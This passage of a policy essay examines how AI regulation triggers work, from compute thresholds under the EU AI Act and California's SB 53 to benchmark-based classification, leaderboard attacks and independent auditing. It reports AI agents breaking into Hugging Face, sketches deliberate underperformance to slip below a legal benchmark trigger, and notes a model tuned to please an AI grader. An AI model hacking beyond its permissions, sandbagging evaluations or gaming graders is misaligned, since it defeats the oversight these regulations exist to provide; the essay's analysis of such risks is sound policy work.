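A developer can avoid a compute threshold on its own, by training a slightly smaller model or choosing a favourable estimate. That doesn't work against a standard, because the official can ignore the change and look at what the model does. But the developer can still try to sway the official by hiring experts to argue that its model is safe, presenting its most reassuring tests, or exaggerating the cost of safeguards, which the developer knows and the official doesn't.

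A developer can also try to delay the official's decision. If extra duties cost $400,000 a month and don't apply until the official decides, the developer can profitably spend up to $2.4 million on a six-month delay. By then it may have replaced the model anyway. Large companies can afford to spend more on delay than small ones, so a standard that looks flexible may in practice be easier on the companies with the most dangerous models.

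Companies lobby over a rule mostly while legislators are writing it, but a standard gives them a reason to lobby over every decision made under it. Each decision also makes the standard a little more like a rule, because the next developer will cite that decision and ask for the same treatment.

### The EU's presumption

The EU AI Act combines a judgment with a fixed number. A model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets this standard.

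A developer notifying the European Commission that its model is above the threshold can argue that, as an exception, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer has to make the case, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. This protects unusual models, such as a very large one that is only good at translation, without making officials prove that every large model is dangerous.

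The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists the criteria the Commission should consider, including the model's size and training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. One criterion, impact on the EU market, has its own threshold. The Act presumes that this impact is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

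This power weakens the incentive to stay just below the threshold. A developer that trains with 9.5×10^24 FLOP and gets the capability of a much larger model could still face the extra duties. But it will worry about this only if it expects the Commission to check. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff just before enforcement began in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

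### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

The Act compares models with the most advanced ones, so a fixed number becomes a worse guide as the largest training runs grow. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was trained with an estimated 46 times the threshold compute. The developer of a model trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold, could now reasonably argue that the model is far behind the most advanced ones.

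Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed the two main thresholds. They expected the total computation available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
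|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The median forecast implies an average of about 37 new models a year above 10^25 FLOP, with the number rising each year. That average is roughly one model a year for each member of the EU's evaluation unit. Not all will fall under the Act, since some developers will never offer their models in Europe and some image or video generators may not count as general-purpose. But the forecast could also be too low, because its database includes only notable models and because companies that modify a model can have duties of their own.

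*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law, and the AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with technology. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The Commission does not appear to have updated the threshold since, and it was still 10^25 FLOP when enforcement began.

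Even if the Commission acted promptly, the threshold could not exactly track the growth in training compute. The European Parliament and the member states have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend this to six, and the compute used in the largest training runs roughly doubles in six months.

A threshold defined relative to the largest training run would update itself. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. However, such a rule would stop applying to models even though their capabilities hadn't changed. Just after Grok-3 came out, the threshold would have been 4.6×10^25 FLOP. At the current rate of growth, it would have passed 10^26 FLOP about six months later, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would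 no longer have been covered. Developers would also need to know their largest competitor's training compute, which is often secret.

A higher threshold would suit a law about the most advanced models. If the EU is more worried about a particular dangerous ability, better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold.

### Classifying models by their benchmark scores

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published a proposal to measure high-impact capabilities more directly. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) would combine a model's scores on several benchmarks into one measure of general capability and compare the result with that of a reference model that officials choose. Their example benchmarks include GPQA Diamond (science), MATH Level 5 (mathematics), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and HumanEval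 (programming).

They would set the weights by principal components analysis, a statistical method for finding the combination of scores that best captures how existing models differ. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, a single number can summarise most of the differences. An expert group would oversee the choice of benchmarks, and officials would update the whole system every six months.

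This would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, but it would also turn benchmarks into legal targets. Suppose the weights are 30% each for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond and 20% each for the other two, and the reference model has a combined score of 75. A new model scores 80% on MMLU-Pro, 70% on GPQA Diamond, 85% on MATH Level 5 and 90% on HumanEval:

0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 85 + 0.2 × 90 = 80

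If the model's GPQA Diamond score fell from 70% to 53%, its total would be 74.9 and it would no longer meet the trigger. The developer might lower the score by training the model to refuse many chemistry and biology questions, and could describe that as a safety measure. The knowledge would still be in the model, and anyone who found a way around the refusals could get it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal includes measures against deliberate underperformance. Marketing also discourages it, since a company can't easily advertise a high score and report a low one to the Commission. But this works only for benchmarks that companies still advertise, and launch announcements now feature newer tests of coding and computer use. A developer could stop publishing results on the Commission's four benchmarks without its customers noticing.

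Contamination creates the opposite error, because a small model that has memorised the answers could face duties meant for a far more capable one. Developers would also learn a model's classification only after training it, whereas they can estimate its compute in advance. The benchmark weights have the same weakness that Lucas found in economic models. Hobbhahn and colleagues' method would estimate them from models whose developers mostly wanted high scores, and the relation between the benchmarks may change once some developers want low ones.

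### California's choices

California has tried several ways of combining a fixed number with judgment. Its vetoed bill SB 1047 used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but some versions would also have covered models with similar capabilities, including those that needed fewer operations because of better training methods. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls that clause "a bit of a fudge" but defends it because AI changes so quickly.

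It would also have been hard to apply. In 2024 no publicly known model exceeded 10^26 operations, so developers would have had no known model to compare theirs with. Legislators dropped the clause before the final vote. Instead, they gave a state agency the job of updating the definition of a covered model every year, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and questioned whether regulation should be based on cost and computation at all, rather than on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which sets its threshold at the same number of operations. An early version let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law only lets a state department recommend changes. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed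 a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. They narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis. Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million thus avoided the heavier duties before the bill became law, without having to adjust anything.

The legislature knew that its thresholds might not last. In one of the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

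The first part of SB 53 to fail was its definition of a reportable incident, not its compute threshold. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state decided that the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI was the kind of company the legislature had in mind, but the definition did not fit what its agents had done. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed his earlier bill.

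California is now moving towards judgment. In November 2026, a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to build its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Officials can't exercise such powers based on a compute figure alone, and they will need experts who can question what a developer tells them.

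### The dispute over a federal threshold

In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers leaked. It classified models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

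Kumar and Manning's forecast supports the direction of his argument, since the number of models above a fixed 10^25 threshold grows every year as computation gets cheaper. But "most of Silicon Valley" is probably an exaggeration, because most AI startups build products on other companies' models, and the 165 models in the forecast would come from far fewer than 165 companies.

Safety advocates had a different complaint. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 achieves little if officials can't do much about the additional models it covers. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not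 Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The three bills before Congress in December, which would let officials stop a model's release, rely much more on judgment. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and that none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how much they require the regulator to decide. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while under the SAFE AI Act the government would write standards that models must meet.

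The SAFE AI Act would also let federal officials limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or limit the inputs to development. An official could therefore set a compute limit for one company and change it later. Such a limit would be harder to game than a number in a statute, but companies would have a strong incentive to lobby over their own limits. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. By then, the largest training runs would be about ten times as big if they kept growing at the current rate.

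### Compute as a first filter

Regulators can use both a fixed number and judgment, at different stages. Heim and Koessler (2024) make the most detailed case for this in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They want officials to use training compute to choose which models to examine, then use tests and risk assessments to decide what the developer must do about them. They would accept some precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

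Compute suits the first stage because developers can estimate it before training, it costs little to calculate, and cloud companies can help verify it. It also rises with the cost of training, so a threshold mostly spares companies that couldn't afford the duties. Heim and Koessler accept that estimates of a model's capabilities or risks would indicate danger better, but capabilities and risks can't be measured as easily or as early.

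A threshold can save money by limiting which models need a thorough test. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them above the threshold, and a thorough test costs $500,000 per model. Five of the models are dangerous, and four of those are above the threshold. Testing only the 20 costs $10 million and finds four dangerous models. Testing the other 980 costs another $490 million and finds the fifth. According to Transformer, many startups could not survive if they had to test every new model. The fifth model might still be dangerous enough to justify a search, but the EU can look for it much more cheaply by using its power to designate individual models.

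Heim and Koessler are less convincing when they argue that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent because a developer that cuts its compute will usually end up with a less capable and therefore less risky model. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, and they wrote before reasoning training had shown how much capability a developer can gain outside pre-training. They did expect better algorithms to gradually weaken the link between compute and capability, and they advised regulators to respond by updating the threshold and adding other measures, such as the number of users.

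Using compute only as a filter also reduces the incentive to stay below the threshold. If crossing the threshold leads to a notification and a test rather than a full set of duties, developers have little reason to shrink a harmless model, though those who expect to fail the test still have reason to shrink theirs.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Some researchers would regulate the companies that build AI models instead of classifying the models themselves. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and suggested a company's yearly spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. Many precautions, such as protecting model weights from thieves or letting employees report dangers safely, already apply to a whole company. A company may also use a powerful model internally for months before releasing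 it.

A trigger based on spending would have picked up the growth in OpenAI's research compute in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. Splitting a training run into parts or distilling a large model into a small one would not help a company avoid the trigger, because its spending on both stages would count.

California and New York already base their heavier duties on a company's revenue. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on putting California's SB 53 into practice (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), still lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the law's effects for years.

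Companies could manipulate their spending figures too, for example by recording research as customer support or moving it to a partner. California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates together with its own, which makes it harder to split a company on paper, but this doesn't cover independent partners. Revenue alone would be a poor trigger, since a supermarket chain earns far more than $500 million without training any models. A company-based rule could also miss a small company that trains one dangerous model cheaply, a case that California's legislature expected to need another law. A spending threshold combined with a power like the EU's to designate individual models would cover both large spenders and small developers of dangerous models.

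### How OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI

Parties to private contracts also have to choose between a fixed number and a judgment. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, its rights to OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would judge when the company had built AGI, so OpenAI could have cut Microsoft off by declaring early that it had.

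The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had since agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. A profit figure is easier to check than a claim about intelligence, but it is a poor measure of what a system can do, because a company could earn that much from a merely useful product or lose money on a brilliant system.

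In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI replaced this with a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but billions of dollars would still have depended on how a few experts interpreted a disputed term, and both companies would have had a strong interest in who sat on the panel.

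The arrangement lasted about six months. Under an amended agreement the companies announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technology's progress. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Neither company can bring those dates closer by changing its accounts or persuading a panel. Fixed dates were enough for the companies because they only needed to divide money, but a regulator needs a trigger that depends on what a model can do.

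## What keeps an indicator informative under pressure?

A trigger based on a model's capabilities needs a test that stays informative after developers learn what depends on the result. Designers can hide the questions or keep replacing them, have someone independent do the measuring, add more indicators, or make decisions depend less on any one score.

### How a hidden test leaks

Keeping test questions private stops a developer from training on them, but the scores still reveal information about the answers. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, participants submit answers to a set of test cases, see a score based on some of them, and try again. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a participant could climb the leaderboard in such a competition without solving the task.

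Suppose the score depends on 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and an attacker submits 1,000 sets of random answers. Each set gets about 50% right, but about half do slightly better by luck. The attacker keeps those 500 or so sets and answers each question the way most of them did. Because each set matches the answer key a little more often than chance, their majority vote matches it noticeably more often. The combined answers would score about 61% on these questions but still get 50% on new ones.

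The inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. A hundred times as many submissions therefore produce about ten times the inflation, until the score nears its ceiling. Kaggle limited how often people could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places, but that rounding was much too fine to prevent this attack.

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, publishes a participant's new score only if it beats their best published score by more than a set margin. Otherwise the participant sees the old score again. The table shows a run with a margin of 2 points, in which the Ladder also rounds each published score to a multiple of 2.

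| Submission | Score on the hidden test | Ordinary leaderboard shows | Ladder shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70 |
| 2 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 70 |
| 3 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 70 |
| 4 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72 |
| 5 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 72 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74 |

With the Ladder, the participant can't tell that the second submission was better than the third, and an attacker needs that information to separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Each lucky jump also makes the next one rarer, because the next guess has to beat a higher score. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows at most with the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises that limit by only 26%, while inflation on the ordinary leaderboard rises tenfold.

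Another version of the Ladder sets the margin with a statistical test of whether the new submission is really better, so organisers don't have to guess it. If two submissions get different results on 10% of 4,000 questions, the new one must score about half a percentage point higher.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 answers. The ordinary leaderboard's scores quickly became too high, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected by chance. They also reran a real Kaggle competition, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. The rerun is evidence that the Ladder does little harm in an honest contest, but few of those teams had overfitted to the leaderboard, so it doesn't show whether the Ladder would stop a determined cheat.

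The Ladder works less well when a participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts, so a participant with ten accounts requires a test ten times as long. Halving the permitted error takes eight times as many questions. A company that enters many private variants of a model, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, is in much the same position as a participant with many accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that runs a separate Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of for each participant, so extra accounts bring no advantage.

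### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100%

The Ladder limits what developers learn from their scores, but they can still prepare for a hidden test by training on similar questions. The designers of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for AI models, tried to prevent this. Each game takes place on a grid of coloured cells and comes with no instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

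According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried every game on ten people and kept only those that at least two of them could finish. To score a level, it divides the number of moves a person needed by the number the model needed and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many moves as a person gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

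Two earlier ARC tests also had private questions, but these closely resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, referred to them by the colours ARC puzzles use, although the instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

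For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore published only 25 games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different in kind. The foundation uses 55 of them to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and reserves the other 55, which it guards more closely, for a competition. It never reports scores on the public games, because anyone can get 100% on them with a program that replays a person's moves.

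ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results in the next table, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the November results in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| Date | Model | Foundation's standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four leading models | 0.5% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
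| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ mainly in what carries over between moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model saves, while the adapted one preserves the model's internal reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the official harness understated the ability of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, the choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. Raising the effort from medium to maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7% in the standard harness, while in the adapted one it scored at least 98% at both settings.

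OpenAI featured the 99.9% score in its launch announcement. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) draws attention to the lower score, but its title overstates the case. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter, which, according to ARC Prize, provides memory rather than advice about the games.

The foundation originally planned to report official scores without a harness. In its early trials, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built for a few public games. On another game it scored 0% either way. A specialised harness can therefore make a model look much better without helping it on new tasks.

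Publishing both scores, as the foundation now does, is better than choosing one. Someone who plans to use OpenAI's memory features will want the higher score, while an investor comparing companies needs a setup that treats their models alike. A regulator testing for a dangerous ability should use whichever harness gives the highest score, because a criminal would also use the harness that works best.

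It is harder to say how much of the rise since March reflects general ability, because outsiders can't see whether a developer trained its model on imitation games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning program in the 2026 competition scored 72.56%. Contestants build their programs for this test, but GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model, scored about the same. The comparison is rough because the contestants faced different private games. A score of around 70% therefore doesn't show whether a model would do equally well on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

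### Replacing the questions

A test that models pass completely can't distinguish the next model from the last, so designers have to add new questions even if the old ones never leak. LiveBench, a language-model benchmark launched in 2024, took its questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. Its designers planned from the start to replace about a sixth of them every month, so that the whole test would change within six months. LiveCodeBench records when each programming problem was published, so testers can use only problems published after a model's training data ends.

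When a benchmark's questions are replaced, scores from different months are no longer comparable. Suppose one model scored 60% in January and another scores 62% on new questions in July. To find out how much better the second model is, testers have to run the first one on the July questions too. If it now scores 52%, the second is 10 points better, not 2. The 8-point drop could mean that the July questions are harder or that the first model had seen some of the January ones, and the scores alone don't show which.

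When developers withdraw old models, as they often do, testers can't rerun those models on a new version of a test to see whether it is harder than the last. Testers could instead reuse a few secret questions in each version, but each reuse would give those questions another chance to leak. An investor choosing between today's models doesn't need to compare versions, but a regulator applying a fixed pass mark does, because a score of 40% shows more ability on a hard version than on an easy one.

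### An experiment with pollution auditors

New questions don't help if the person marking the answers wants the developer to do well. In many industries, companies choose and pay their own outside auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, an industrial state in India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

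The state required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measured their air and water pollution three times a year. The scheme had several safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Yet factories could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it would have cost to take the measurements.

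Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to divide 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system, and the researchers changed four things about it for the other.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that factories in the other group reported paying.
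- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had engineers recheck some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those factories, 29% of audit readings falsely put pollution below the legal limit, many of them just below it. A factory that appears barely compliant may attract less attention than one that appears to pollute very little. French employers who reported 49 workers seem to have similarly chosen a figure just under a threshold.

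Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories cut theirs most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

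Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, though they have some weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The changes probably depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no repeat visits, and a factory could pay its auditor extra for a good report if auditors weren't assigned at random.

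### Who pays for AI tests?

AI developers are about to hire auditors much as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. By then, each will also set up an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. They have until the end of January to adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

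These commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The published deadlines also don't mention random assignment, central payment or repeat tests. An auditor that wants more work from the same six companies will have a reason to be lenient. Concern for its reputation might not prevent this, since Gujarat's auditors had reputations too, and factories may have valued a reputation for leniency.

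The dispute over FrontierMath shows that a developer can also have too much influence over a test that somebody else runs. Epoch AI announced this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. In December, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch then acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about its role.

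Epoch said its contract had kept it from disclosing the funding earlier, and admitted that it should have been more open. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see. The public version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That result doesn't prove that OpenAI had cheated, because Epoch used a different selection of problems than OpenAI had, and OpenAI had probably given its model more computation. But nobody would have had to rely on a verbal promise if OpenAI had paid for the test without seeing the answers.

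OpenAI reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Developers and investors can trust such a score more if the testers disclose who paid for the problems, who could see them, and how the model did on the ones its developer couldn't see.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access, whoever pays them. METR, for example, saw the internal version of Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic allowed it. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government, so its income doesn't come from developers, but it still needs their cooperation to test models before release. Hashim and colleagues regard the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside the companies, as the strongest of the three bills before Congress. But experience in Gujarat suggests that the independent testers in the other two bills could also work well if the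 companies didn't choose them.

A regulator could copy the experiment fairly closely. Developers would pay into a common fund, the regulator would draw a tester for each model from an approved list, and a second team would repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. The accuracy bonus would be the hardest part to copy. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings because they follow a standard method, but two teams testing an AI model for a dangerous ability could agree because neither tried hard enough to find it. A bonus for agreement would then reward both for doing little, so it would be better to pay extra to a team that finds an ability the other missed.

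There may also be too few qualified testers. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko warns that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Independent auditors can't report an ability that nobody knows how to measure, even if they prevent the developer from influencing the result.

### Adding indicators for what developers neglect

A company whose auditors are honest may still concentrate on whatever they measure. In a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, an employee divides his effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A large bonus for the measurable task draws effort away from the rest. If the neglected work matters enough and nobody can measure it, the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

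Suppose an AI developer has 100 engineer-weeks to divide between improving a model's coding skill, which a benchmark measures, and its understanding of what users want, which the benchmark doesn't measure. A model needs both, so let its usefulness be the square root of the product of the two numbers of weeks. An even split gives 50. If the developer spends 80 weeks on coding because investors care about the benchmark, the benchmark score rises but usefulness falls to 40. With 95 weeks on coding, the score rises further and usefulness falls to 22.

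GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example. Mowshowitz describes it as very intelligent but bad at working out what the user wants, and thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had more work to do on making its new models "nice to work with." Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict this problem, but these remarks don't show that benchmarks caused it.

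A second indicator helps if it covers what the first one leaves out. In the example, adding another coding benchmark would give the developer another reason to neglect users. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest assigning easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. In an AI company, that could mean a safety team whose pay doesn't depend on launch dates or benchmark results.

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) recommends that the European Commission, when applying the EU AI Act, consider safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour, together with measures of general capability. He points out that a very capable model isn't necessarily dangerous and that a less capable one could still help with a cyberattack. One safety benchmark, AILuminate, mixes public and private questions to prevent gaming. But Vanschoren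 accepts that safety benchmarks are less mature than capability benchmarks, and that many of them contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

A law that uses two indicators is harder to avoid if exceeding either threshold triggers its duties than if both must be exceeded. Suppose the duties would cost a developer $5 million, while keeping its capability score below the threshold would cost $3 million and keeping its danger score below the threshold would cost $4 million. If the duties apply only when both scores are above their thresholds, the developer will spend $3 million to lower its capability score. If either score is enough, it would have to lower both for $7 million, so it will accept the duties. The drawback of the second rule is that it covers more harmless models, because an error in either test can trigger the duties.

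Vanschoren proposes saving money by giving the expensive safety tests only to models that exceed a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk uses. This is reasonable, but it gives developers more reason to game the capability test, because a model that scores below the threshold may avoid the safety tests. Testing a few randomly chosen models from below the threshold would reduce that incentive.

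### Relying less on a score that people can manipulate

Developers inflate a score more when more depends on it. Frankel and Kartik conclude in their companion paper that a decision-maker should therefore respond less strongly to the score than its current accuracy justifies.

Take an investor who uses benchmark scores to estimate how far each model's capability is above or below average. The investor multiplies a model's lead in the score by a weight w. If w is 0.5, a 20-point lead in the score counts as a 10-point lead in capability. As in the first section, capability has a standard deviation of 10 points and gaming is unrelated to it. Since gaming rises in proportion to the stakes, let its standard deviation be 10w. The investor's average squared error is then

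100 × (1 − w)² + 100 × w⁴

The first term is the error from discounting real differences between models. The second is the error from gaming, which grows quickly with the weight because a higher weight both encourages gaming and passes more of it on to the investor's estimate.

| Weight on the score | Spread of gaming | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the score) | 0 points | 10.0 points |
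| 0.59 (smallest error) | 5.9 points | 5.4 points |
| 0.68 (best response to existing gaming) | 6.8 points | 5.6 points |
| 1 (takes the score at face value) | 10 points | 10.0 points |

In this example, taking the score at face value is as bad as ignoring it. An investor who discounts the score for existing gaming will settle on a weight of 0.68. The best weight is lower, at 0.59, because a slight reduction from 0.68 barely reduces accuracy but gives developers less reason to game the score. This further reduction lowers the typical error only from 5.6 points to 5.4. Most of the improvement over taking the score at face value comes from the initial discount to 0.68.

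The lower weight is also hard to maintain. Once developers game less in response, the scores are more accurate, and an investor could make a better estimate by raising the weight to 0.74. Developers who expect this will game more from the start. A regulator can commit to the lower weight by writing it into a rule, and a company can write it into a contract. Investors in the stock market can't commit in this way, because each one gains by using the scores as well as possible and has almost no influence on how much developers game them.

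A legal threshold is an extreme case because a one-point difference can decide whether all the duties apply. Spreading the duties across several thresholds makes a one-point difference matter less. American regulators did something similar for banks when they replaced the $50 billion threshold with four categories.

### Random checks, audit trails and expiry dates

A regulator or buyer can check whether cheating inflated a score by reading a random sample of the test records, without repeating the whole test. If a model cheated in 20% of the tasks it passed, a checker who reads the full records of 15 randomly chosen passes has a 96% chance of finding at least one case. If it cheated in only 1% of them, the checker would need about 300 records for the same confidence, but cheating that rare would hardly change the score. The developer has to hand over all the records before learning which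 ones the checker will read, or it could leave out those that show cheating.

Ganhotra proposes that published scores follow the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark and which tasks they removed, which requirements in the tests are missing from the model's instructions, what the organisers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are more reliable than the rest, it would also include a separate score for those. He wants companies to meet the same standard for their private benchmarks.

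The separate score can change the result. Suppose reviewers find that 80 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 tasks | 390 solved (78%) | 400 solved (80%) |
| 80 faulty tasks | 20 solved | 50 solved |
| 420 sound tasks | 370 solved (88%) | 350 solved (83%) |

Model B leads on the whole benchmark only because it solved more of the faulty tasks, perhaps by having memorized their answers. Outsiders can't exclude the faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified or SWE-Bench Pro scores, because OpenAI published the overall findings of its two audits but not a list of the tasks it judged faulty, according to Ganhotra.

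An audit trail lets other people find errors, but only if somebody reads it. It can't show what a developer put into its training data unless the developer discloses that too. For tests of dangerous abilities, developers would have to give the trail to a regulator in confidence.

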